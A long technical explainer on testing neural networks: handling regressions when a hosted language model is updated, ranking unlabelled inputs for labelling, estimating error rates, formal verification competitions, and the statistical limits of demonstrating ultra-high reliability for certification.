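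Other studies suggest that these problems also occur outside Zenseact. *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* identifies entanglement between components and declining model performance as the two main problems in running tests. You, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 developers from several fields for *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* and also found that systems that keep changing are hard to test.

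Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, asked how people find and fix the causes of failures. Their results are preliminary, based on four interviews with academic researchers. The participants often relied on print statements and their own scripts, and found that existing tools gave little help with causes. One found that a network was especially inaccurate on names associated with a particular ethnic group, so they collected more data with such names and retrained it. Retraining is a sensible repair for those names, but it can also change the results for every other name.

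### When a supplier changes the model

Many products now use a language model that another company hosts and updates. The product's developers write the instructions, or prompt, but do not control the weights. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that suppliers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so developers cannot keep using a tested version indefinitely.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured the effect of changing the model while keeping the prompt the same. They had models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. With a simple prompt, moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to version 3.5 raised exact agreement from 46.8% to 54.1% on one dataset and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another. But the newer version misgraded 5.7% of the cases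 that the older one had graded correctly.

Some updates made the overall score much worse. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, agreement on the first dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. With a more elaborate prompt that broke each query into questions, the same update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. Developers therefore can't predict from a supplier's benchmark scores how an update will work with their own prompt. Random variation probably doesn't explain such large changes, since agreement varied by less than 0.1 percentage points when Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times.

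Developers with access to a language model's weights can try to reduce regressions. *MUSCLE* (2024) trains an adapter, a small add-on to the new model, to stay compatible with the old one. On one multiple-choice task, the adapter reduced regressions between Llama 1 and Llama 2 from 10.3% to 6.1%. On another task, regressions between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2 rose from 3.1% to 3.3%.

Customers of a hosted model usually have to rely on tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a frozen suite of important cases and past failures automatically whenever the supplier, model version or prompt changes. The wording of an answer may change, but new factual errors or weaker refusals count as regressions. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) similarly proposes written rules for the model's behaviour, tests grouped by type of risk, and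 a gate that blocks any update that falls short.

A gate works only if developers know that an update has happened, and suppliers sometimes change a model without changing its version number. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detect such changes by repeatedly sending the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens of its reply. These vary a little between requests, so the method compares averages. If the average log probabilities of two tokens move from −1.2 and −2.0 to −1.3 and −2.3, the mean shift is (0.1 + 0.3)/2, or 0.2. The method then shuffles the old and new measurements together many times to estimate how often chance alone produces a shift that large.

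Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models from ten suppliers for more than four months and found 36 likely changes at six suppliers, or 0.8 to 2.2 per model per year. But only 23% of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many suppliers, return the probabilities the method needs. The method also cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or show whether answers have become worse, so an alarm is only a reason to rerun the frozen test suite.

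## Which inputs are worth labelling?

A person has to supply each label, though developers can reuse it whenever they retrain the network. A runway camera that takes ten pictures a second records 36,000 in an hour of flight, and one person would need 100 hours to label them at ten seconds each. Feng, Wan and colleagues note in *DeepGini* (2019) that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years.

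Test prioritisation ranks unlabelled inputs by how likely the network is to get them wrong. People label the highest-ranked inputs first and stop when the budget runs out. The tester has to run the network on every input to rank them, but this takes far less time than labelling. The ranking depends on the network's outputs, so the tester has to redo it after retraining.

### Scores based on class probabilities

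Most classifiers end with a softmax function, which converts the network's outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. Testers treat these numbers as probabilities, one per class. The DeepGini score is:

DeepGini(x) = 1 − Σ p_c²

Here p_c is the probability of class c. The score is the chance that two classes drawn at random with these probabilities will differ. An even split between two classes scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 1 − (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.18, so people would label the evenly split input first.

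Older scores use the same probabilities. The simplest is 1 minus the highest probability. Entropy, from information theory, is:

H(x) = −Σ p_c log p_c

The table applies all three to four inputs that Feng and colleagues use as an example.

| Input | Class probabilities | DeepGini | 1 − highest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
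| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.05 |

Each score gives the order D, A, C, B. With two classes, the scores always give the same order, because each depends only on the higher probability. With more classes, the order can differ. For example, the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 score lower than 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on DeepGini (0.50 against 0.56) but higher on the simplest score (0.5 against 0.4).

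### Repeated runs and surprise

A network that outputs a distance has no class probabilities, but testers can measure how much its output varies under small random changes to the network. Many developers train networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step to reduce overfitting. They normally turn dropout off after training. If a tester leaves it on and runs the same image T times, the outputs differ, and their variance can serve as the score:

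Var(x) = (1/T) × Σ fₜ(x)² − mean²

Here fₜ(x) is the output of run t, and the mean is over all T runs. Outputs of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres have a variance of about 0.007, while outputs of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 metres have a variance of about 0.43. For a classifier, the tester averages the class probabilities over the runs and calculates the entropy of the averages.

Testers can also rank inputs by surprise, which compares an input's activations with those from the training data.

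### Experiments on digits and runways

Researchers judge a ranking by plotting the share of failures found against the share of inputs labelled and measuring the area under the curve. This area is called the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), although researchers usually count every wrong answer as a separate fault. A random order scores about 50%. If M of the N inputs fail, a perfect order scores 1 − M/(2N), which is 85% when 30% of the inputs fail.

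In *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) trained four classifiers on MNIST and tested them on EMNIST, an extension of MNIST. They reported each ranking's area as a percentage of a perfect ranking's area. Entropy, dropout and distance-based surprise all scored between 87% and 95%, while a random order would have scored 51% to 58%. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score, and prioritisation helped least with the network that had the most failures. Entropy scored 94.8% on the most accurate network, which got 95.7% of the new digits right, and 87.9% on the least accurate, which got 72.9% right.

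Byun and colleagues used pictures from a flight simulator for the runway task, TaxiNet. Ranking the pictures by the variance over 100 dropout runs scored 86.2% on one network and 77.6% on another. With ten runs, the scores were 82.8% and 74.9%. One highly ranked picture came from near an intersection, where no centreline was visible.

Byun also reports a result in which the top 20% of inputs contained 80% of the failures. Labelling that fifth would find four times as many failures as labelling a random fifth.

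### Do complex scores work better?

Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with rankings based on neuron coverage and surprise coverage. For one digit classifier, they rescaled APFD so that the worst possible order scored 0 and the best scored 1. DeepGini scored 0.984 and took less than half a second. K-multisection coverage scored 0.599 and took more than nine hours.

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison with 39 methods and 32,200 trained models. They confirmed that DeepGini beats coverage, but found no significant difference between DeepGini and the simplest score. The table gives some of their APFD results. The corrupted set contains the ordinary digits plus digits altered by, for example, noise or blur.

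| Method | Digits | Digits, corrupted set | CIFAR-10 photographs | Film reviews | Time for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2% | 87.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| 1 − highest probability | 98.2% | 88.1% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| Entropy | 98.2% | 87.3% | 71.0% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| Dropout, 200 runs | 97.4% | 90.6% | not tested | 60.4% | 221 s |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5% | 69.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 1,060 s |
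| Neuron coverage | 38.6% | 45.0% | 48.6% | 26.5% | 11 s |

The first three methods tie on film reviews because the reviews have only two classes, positive and negative. Dropout did best on the corrupted set but did worse than the simple scores on ordinary digits and film reviews.

The benefit for retraining was much smaller. When Weiss and Tonella added highly ranked inputs to the training data, none of the main methods improved accuracy by more than 1.6 percentage points over adding randomly chosen inputs. In Byun and colleagues' experiments, prioritised digits helped the two most accurate networks more than random digits did. For the least accurate network, three of the five rankings did worse than random choice. These were single training runs, so chance may explain some of the differences.

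*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 existing methods and a new one on four image and two text datasets. The results also favour the simple scores over most newer methods. None of the existing methods designed to exploit particular causes of failure had a better average rank than entropy.

### Confident errors

The weakness of all the probability scores is that the more confident an error is, the later people label it. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of an ostrich a probability of 0.99 for "panda" and 0.01 for "ostrich". The picture's DeepGini score is about 0.02, so it ranks below a correctly classified picture with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

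As an illustration based on Byun's result, if 500 of 10,000 inputs fail and the 2,000 ranked highest contain 80% of the failures, a tester who labels only those 2,000 finds 400 failures and misses 100. If the ranking uses a probability score, the missed failures are those in which the network gave its wrong answer a high probability. Byun and colleagues suggest using the same scores in operation, to switch to a back-up system when an output looks unreliable. But such a monitor would tend to miss the same kind of error, so the failures that testers left unlabelled would be the ones most likely to get past it.

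One remedy is to look at how the network changed during training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, select 30 saved versions of the network, including the final one, and compare their class probabilities:

TVD(x) = average over saved versions of ½ × Σ |p_c(saved) − p_c(final)|

Suppose the final version gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and two earlier versions give 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.8 and 0.2. The three versions' distances from the final one are 0, 0.5 and 0.1, so the average is 0.2. Liu and colleagues combine this average with the gap between the final version's two highest probabilities. Their method improved failure finding by 4.9% to 20.6% over its competitors within the first 500 tests, and by 1.5% to 16.6% over whole test sets. The method requires saved versions, which a customer who buys a finished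 network may not have. It also offers little help if every saved version made the same confident error.

Li and colleagues' method, DuFP, compares an input with the training data. It measures the distance from the input's activations in the last hidden layer to nearby training examples of each class. If r₁ is the distance for the predicted class and r₂ the distance for its closest competitor, then for classes of equal size:

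- ambiguity grows with r₁/r₂
- atypicality grows with r₁

If one image has distances of 0.2 and 0.6 and another has 0.4 and 1.2, both have the same ambiguity, but the second ranks higher because it is twice as far from the training examples. DuFP takes logarithms, rescales both measures to between 0 and 1, and usually gives ambiguity a weight of 0.8 and atypicality a weight of 0.2. DuFP can still miss an error if the network's activations place an image among training examples of the wrong class.

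### What happens when the data shift?

APFD can drop on shifted data even when the ranking is no worse, because the highest possible score falls when more inputs fail. In Weiss and Tonella's CIFAR-10 results, adding corrupted images lowered DeepGini's score from 70.9% to 68.9%. But accuracy also fell, which lowered the maximum from about 85% to 82%, so DeepGini achieved about 84% of the maximum in both cases. On digits, that share fell from about 99% to 91%.

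Li and colleagues tested ordinary inputs, corrupted inputs, and an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. Each cell gives the APFD for these three sets in that order.

| Dataset | Entropy | DuFP |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.9 / 54.8 / 52.0% | 87.5 / 55.9 / 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.8 / 70.8 / 50.8% | 78.8 / 72.5 / 55.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.7 / 87.7 / 50.3% | 90.9 / 90.0 / 65.8% |
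| ImageNet, 100 classes | 86.2 / 85.0 / 83.6% | 87.4 / 86.6 / 85.1% |
| News articles | 85.1 / 73.2 / 75.8% | 86.3 / 74.8 / 76.5% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 90.6 / 80.8 / 82.6% | 95.6 / 81.8 / 84.7% |

On the adversarial sets for the three simplest image datasets, entropy did barely better than a random order. If half the inputs in such a set fail, the maximum score is 75%, so DuFP's 65.8% on house numbers is a large improvement. Its gains on corrupted data were only 1 to 2.3 percentage points. DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes per dataset, while entropy took less than a tenth of a second. So far, the evidence for DuFP comes from its developers.

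Weiss and Tonella had warned that adversarial examples make probability scores look too good. An attack that changes an image just enough to produce a wrong answer leaves the top two classes with nearly equal probabilities, which these scores detect easily. The near-random results on house numbers suggest that other attacks, or stronger settings, cause confident errors. A test with one kind of attack therefore cannot show how a score will perform on shifted data in general.

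### Finding failures and estimating accuracy

A sample that is good for finding failures gives a misleading error rate. Take the 10,000 inputs with 500 failures again, a true error rate of 5%. The top 2,000 contain 400 failures, and the other 8,000 contain 100. A tester who can label 400 inputs picks 320 at random from the top group and 80 from the rest. On average, the sample contains:

| Group | Inputs | Labelled | Failures found | Weight of each label |
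|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 2,000 | 320 | 64 | 6.25 |
| The rest | 8,000 | 80 | 1 | 100 |

The sample has 65 failures in 400 labels, an error rate of 16.25%, more than three times the true rate. To correct this, the tester weights each label by the number of inputs it represents, which is 1 divided by the input's probability of selection:

estimated error rate = (64 × 6.25 + 1 × 100) / 10,000 = 5%

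The correction works only if every input had a known, non-zero chance of selection. If the tester had labelled only the 400 highest-ranked inputs, no weights could recover the error rate, because the other 9,600 inputs would have had no chance of selection.

The estimate also varies by chance. Each failure found among the lower-ranked inputs adds one percentage point, so finding two instead of one raises the estimate to 6%. The standard error is about 1.1 points, roughly the same as for 400 inputs chosen at random from the whole set, but the random sample would contain only about 20 failures instead of 65. Labelling 200 inputs from each group would reduce the standard error to about 0.85 points and still find about 42 failures. Labelling lower-ranked inputs may also reveal errors made with high confidence.

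Other methods choose a small sample that resembles the full set. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 selection methods on finding failures, estimating accuracy and choosing data for retraining, using images, text and Android apps under five kinds of shift. Methods that choose varied inputs estimated accuracy better than methods designed to estimate it. However, a rule that always picks the most varied inputs gives no selection probabilities, so testers cannot calculate a margin of error as they can for a weighted random sample.

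A collection of past failures can also mislead developers who compare versions. In the earlier example of two equally accurate networks, the retrained version corrected 200 of the old one's 500 failures but added 200 of its own. On a test set of those 500 failures, the retrained version would score 40% and the old one 0%.

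## Can proof or statistics give a guarantee?

A test shows what a network does with one input. Formal verification and statistical testing both aim to cover untested inputs. A formal proof shows that the network behaves acceptably on every input in a defined set. Statistical testing uses a random sample to put an upper limit on how often the network will fail in use.

### Proving a property of two neurons

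Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, usually work on properties of this form:

for every input x in set X, the output f(x) is in set Y

Goodloe gives a more general version in which the acceptable outputs can depend on the input.

If both inputs are between 0 and 1, the output of the two-neuron network that computes |x1 − x2| never exceeds 1, because two numbers in that range are never more than 1 apart. Testing cannot prove this property, because there are infinitely many pairs of inputs.

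The simplest automatic method calculates a range for each neuron. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron outputs between 0 and 1 after ReLU, and so does the second. The network adds the two, so its output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it includes the case where both neurons output 1, which would require x1 and x2 each to be larger than the other.

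Splitting the problem on the sign of x1 − x2 removes this impossible case:

- If x1 ≥ x2, the second neuron outputs 0, so the network outputs x1 − x2, which is at most 1.
- If x1 < x2, the first neuron outputs 0, so the network outputs x2 − x1, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

Leading verifiers need fewer splits because they use tighter bounds. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines and keep track of how the lines depend on the inputs. With z = x1 − x2, the first neuron's output is at most (z + 1)/2, and the second neuron's is at most (−z + 1)/2. The two bounds add up to 1, which proves the property without a split. For the damaged network, whose first neuron computes ReLU(x1 − 0.9x2), the same method gives a bound of about 1.03, so the verifier still has to split.

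After splitting, the verifier would find that the damaged network also has the property, since its output never exceeds 1. A stricter property would expose the damage. If the output must be within 0.05 of |x1 − x2|, the inputs 1 and 1 are a counterexample, because the damaged network outputs 0.1 instead of 0.

### Why the number of cases can explode

Each split on a neuron's sign can double the number of cases, so a proof may need as many cases as the network has paths, up to 2ⁿ for n ReLU neurons. Verifiers usually need far fewer. When the input region X is small, many neurons keep the same sign throughout it, and a good bound can settle a case without further splits.

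Some small networks are still hard to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems that encode logic puzzles called 3-SAT as networks. The solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or b or c", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Subtracting all such outputs from 1 gives a network that can reach 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. Extra neurons rule out values between 0 and 1. A verifier that could quickly determine whether any given network can reach a given output could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle, and no known method does that in a time that grows only polynomially with the puzzle's size.

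The difficulty of proving a property also depends on how the network computes its function. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more neurons change sign within X but the outputs stay the same. This doesn't affect whether the property holds, but it makes the proof take longer.

### What verifiers can do now

In 2022, Goodloe wrote that formal methods worked very well on small neural networks but did not scale. The annual VNN-COMP competition is a good measure of progress since then. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit within which the verifier has to prove the property or find a counterexample.

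*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%. Excluding the 1,080 problems that involved small text classifiers, it solved 92%. The table shows the winner's results on seven tasks, the last two of which were outside the main track.

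| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing, with generated images | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Text classification | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
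| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Verifiers can now handle some networks with over a hundred million parameters, but a network's size is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. For example, some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel vary, while the much smaller transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. For three of the photograph tasks (TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and the transformers), the problem-setters had removed images that a basic method could verify, so the winner's share would be higher if all images were counted.

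The 2026 competition was larger, with 3,373 main-track problems on 467 networks. Second place went to vibecheck, a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Verification software has therefore become much quicker to build. Goodloe's other objection was that engineers can write precise specifications for only a few learned components, and faster verifiers do not help with that.

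### Collision avoidance and photographs

ACAS Xu shows what verification can do when a specification exists. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each network scores five manoeuvres, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. An engineer can require, for example, that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. X is then a range of distances, angles and speeds, and a proof covers every encounter in that range.

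Researchers wrote ten such properties and applied them to the networks in 186 combinations. Early verifiers took between seconds and days per combination, and left some unfinished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 with a time limit of under two minutes per combination. All three found that the network violated the property in 47 of them, about a quarter.

For photographs, nobody can write down the set of all images that show a pedestrian. Researchers instead start from one image x₀ and prove local robustness, meaning that small changes do not alter the network's answer:

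for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, N(x) = N(x₀)

Here N(x) is the class the network chooses, and ‖x − x₀‖ is usually the largest change to any single pixel. The formula does not mention the correct answer, so a network that calls a pedestrian a lamp post can be perfectly robust. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network gets right and that a verifier has proved robust. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for networks that developers had trained specifically to be robust and verifiable:

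| Photographs | Allowed change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsolved after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 brightness levels out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The networks trained to withstand larger changes were much less accurate on unchanged images. Goodloe cites evidence that image classifiers can be robust or accurate, but not both.

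These proofs cover changes of two brightness levels, which are barely visible. They do not cover shifting a white line on a black background by one pixel, which changes some pixels by 255 levels. One competition task involves camera movement, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The winner solved 99 of that task's 100 problems in 2025.

The taxiing task uses an image generator in front of the network, so the inputs to the combined system are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that control the look of the scene, rather than pixels. A proof can then cover a whole range of positions, which is much closer to what an engineer wants to know. But it covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include snowy scenes.

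The text task has a similar limit. Its networks classify sentences that a separate language model has converted into lists of 30 numbers. Each property covers a box just big enough to contain the lists for one sentence and a set of its paraphrases. Another paraphrase might fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model.

### Can the verifier be wrong?

Verifiers are programs, so they have bugs. In one set of 50 problems in the 2025 competition, every property was false, but the problem-setters had made the counterexamples hard to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported proofs for 12 of the properties, and another tool, CORA, did so for 18.

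Rounding can also undermine a proof, because a verifier's proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round, and different machines round differently. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Rounding also affected the rankings. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, which put it first on that task under a strict rule for counterexamples. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, counterexamples from other tools contradicted 19 of its proofs and it came last. The organisers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

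A correct proof about a network also does not cover the aircraft it controls, because the network's output changes the aircraft's position, which changes the network's next input. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al., 2026) describes a competition for tools that analyse this whole loop, separate from VNN-COMP, which covers only the network.

### How many tests without a failure?

Statistics can say something about a network without a formal specification, as long as somebody can judge each output. Suppose a network fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to rule out a failure probability of p or higher chooses n so that a network this bad would rarely pass, with a probability of at most α:

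(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(α)

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality reverses in the last step because ln(1 − p) is negative. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and the required number of tests is roughly 3/p.

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
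| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that the network is good enough. If the true failure probability were 1 in 1,000 or more, at least 95% of test runs of this length would include a failure.

These numbers assume that every test passes. To allow for one failure in the 1-in-1,000 case, a tester has to plan about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995. An image classifier that is 95% accurate would fail about 150 of 2,995 tests. For most perception networks, a tester can therefore easily show that single outputs are not reliable enough, so the rest of the system has to cope with the errors.

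At ten seconds per label, one person would need a little over eight hours to label 2,995 images and about 950 years, working without a break, to label three billion.

### One failure in a billion

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applied this kind of calculation to aircraft software. The strictest requirements allowed a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹ for a flight of up to ten hours. At a constant failure rate, that means an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testing one copy in real time would therefore take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

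Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise argue that requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often still beyond what they can demonstrate. A Bayesian calculation leads to the same limit. If an assessor begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is:

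t / (t + s)

A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only an even chance of another thousand. For the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight to be one in a billion, t must again be about 10¹⁰ hours. An assessor who starts out more confident can manage with less testing, but that initial confidence also needs evidence.

Computing power limits testing less than it did in 1993, but nobody could confirm that simulated tests were realistic enough. A system that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours, so each may fail with a probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes about 10¹⁵ tests. A computing cluster that rendered and checked a million simulated images a second would need about 34 years, and a bigger cluster would need less. But the simulator would have to reproduce situations that cause one failure in 10¹⁵ images,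 at about the right frequency, and checking that it did would take more real flights than anyone could gather.

Redundancy is another possible shortcut. Suppose three separately developed programs vote, and each fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 3 in 10¹² inputs. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify this independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Networks trained on similar data share errors too, so three image classifiers that vote may all miss the same pedestrian.

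Testing can easily fail to reveal that the versions' failures are not independent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies a joint failure about once in several billion hours. If the true figure is once in ten million hours, a tester would most likely see no joint failure in 100 years and might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

### When does the calculation apply?

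The formula for n assumes that the tests come from the operating distribution, the frequencies with which inputs occur in use. Suppose snowy images make up 1% of the taxiing network's inputs, and the network fails on half of them and on nothing else. Its failure probability is then 5 in 1,000. If a tester used 2,995 dry-weather images, the network would pass every test, and the tester would conclude that it fails less than once in 1,000 inputs. The formula also does not apply to images that a tester chose to raise coverage or expose failures, because they do not follow the operating distribution either.

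Independence is just as easy to violate. A camera that takes ten pictures a second delivers 2,995 frames in five minutes, all of the same runway in the same light. If the network handles one frame correctly, it will probably handle the next one correctly too. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for such groups:

equivalent independent tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per flight, and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same flight. For 100 flights with 30 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 194 independent tests. If none fails, the tester can rule out only failure probabilities above about 1.5%, rather than above 0.1%. When no frame fails, the data contain no information about ρ, so the tester has to estimate it some other way. Counting each flight as a single test is safer, but 2,995 tests then require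 2,995 flights.

Testing also depends on judging the outputs correctly. If an oracle misses half the failures, 2,995 passes rule out only failure probabilities of 2 in 1,000 or more. If it misses all failures of one kind, no number of tests will reveal them. Wrong labels can also make correct outputs look like failures. At MNIST's rate of label errors, a perfect digit classifier would appear to fail four or five times in 2,995 tests. Testers can recheck every apparent failure by hand, but they will not notice a wrong label that matches the network's wrong answer.

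Finally, the network has to stay the same during testing. A developer who finds a failure after 2,000 tests and retrains the network has to restart the count from zero.

### Weighting robustness by how often inputs occur

Proofs about small regions and statistics about use can support each other. One kind of reliability model divides the input space into cells and estimates two numbers for each: Op(i), the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λ(i), the share of such inputs that the network gets wrong. The overall failure probability is:

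p = Σ Op(i) × λ(i)

With three large cells for the taxiing network, the calculation might look like this:

| Cell | Share of inputs in use | Share the network gets wrong | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Snow | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |

The network fails on 0.38% of inputs. A plain average of the three failure rates would give 7%, because it treats snow and dry weather as equally common. Developers can also use the frequency weights to decide where to work, since more than half of the failures come from the rarest condition.

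To use local robustness, a tester makes the cells so small that all the images in each cell should have the same label. If a verifier proves that the network gives that label throughout the cell, λ(i) is 0. Otherwise the tester can estimate λ(i) by testing the network on random changes to an image within the cell.

The proofs don't cover inputs outside the examined cells. If the proved cells hold 60% of the inputs in use, the proofs alone guarantee only that the network fails on no more than 40%. Coverage is far lower for photographs. A new picture of the same runway will almost never match an old one to within two brightness levels at every pixel, so proofs around 10,000 test images cover practically none of the images the camera will take. The tester has to assume, without proof, that unexamined cells behave like the examined ones near them. Larger cells in a generative model's latent space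 hold more of the probability, but then both Op(i) and the proofs depend on that model.

A simpler combination avoids estimating Op(i). The tester draws images at random from the operating distribution, so that common conditions count for more, and runs a verifier on each one. If CIFAR-10's test photographs were such a sample, a certified accuracy of 66.0% on 10,000 of them would mean, with 95% confidence, that for about 65% to 67% of future photographs, the network would give the correct label and keep it under any change of up to two levels. This is a sound statement about robustness to tiny changes, but the percentage is far below the reliability that a critical function needs.

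### Can a new version inherit the old one's evidence?

Strictly speaking, retraining a network invalidates every earlier proof about it and every count of tests it passed. This may be only a small problem for proofs, because the specification still applies and a computer can rerun the verification. Checking all 186 ACAS Xu problems, for example, would take six hours even if each one ran to its time limit.

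Repeating millions of labelled tests is harder, so developers would like to carry some evidence over. One argument compares the two versions directly. The new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if their outputs differ, so:

p(new) ≤ p(old) + d

Here d is the probability that the two versions give different answers. Estimating d requires only a random sample of unlabeled inputs from use. If the versions agree on three million independent inputs, d is below about one in a million with 95% confidence, and almost all of the old version's record applies to the new one. This works for minor changes, such as storing the weights with slightly less precision, but not for ordinary retraining, which changes too many answers even when the data stay the same. Even then, the comparison reduces labeling, because to find out which version is more accurate, people need to label only the images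 on which the two differ.

Verifiers may eventually replace the sample with a proof. The property format that VNN-COMP introduced in 2026 lets one property refer to several networks, so an engineer can ask whether an old and a new version differ by more than a set amount anywhere in X.

A second argument, that a development process with a good record will probably produce another version that meets the target, has weak statistical support. If the same team, data and training method have produced ten versions that all met the target, the formula for failure-free tests, applied to versions instead of inputs, gives 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of the versions from this process would miss it. Even this assumes that the versions are independent and that the process has not changed.

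The third argument is that each repair makes the software better. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the failure rates of successive versions and extend it to the next one. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of debugging. According to the curve, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the strictest aviation target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show up in testing. These models suit neural networks even less well, because retraining can cause regressions.

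## What evidence do certifiers accept?

Nobody can test aviation software for long enough to demonstrate the failure rates that the strictest rules require, so certifiers rely heavily on evidence about how engineers developed it. Under DO-178C, that evidence includes traceability from code to requirements. Learned weights lack this traceability because engineers cannot point to a requirement that makes a particular weight 0.31 rather than 0.29.

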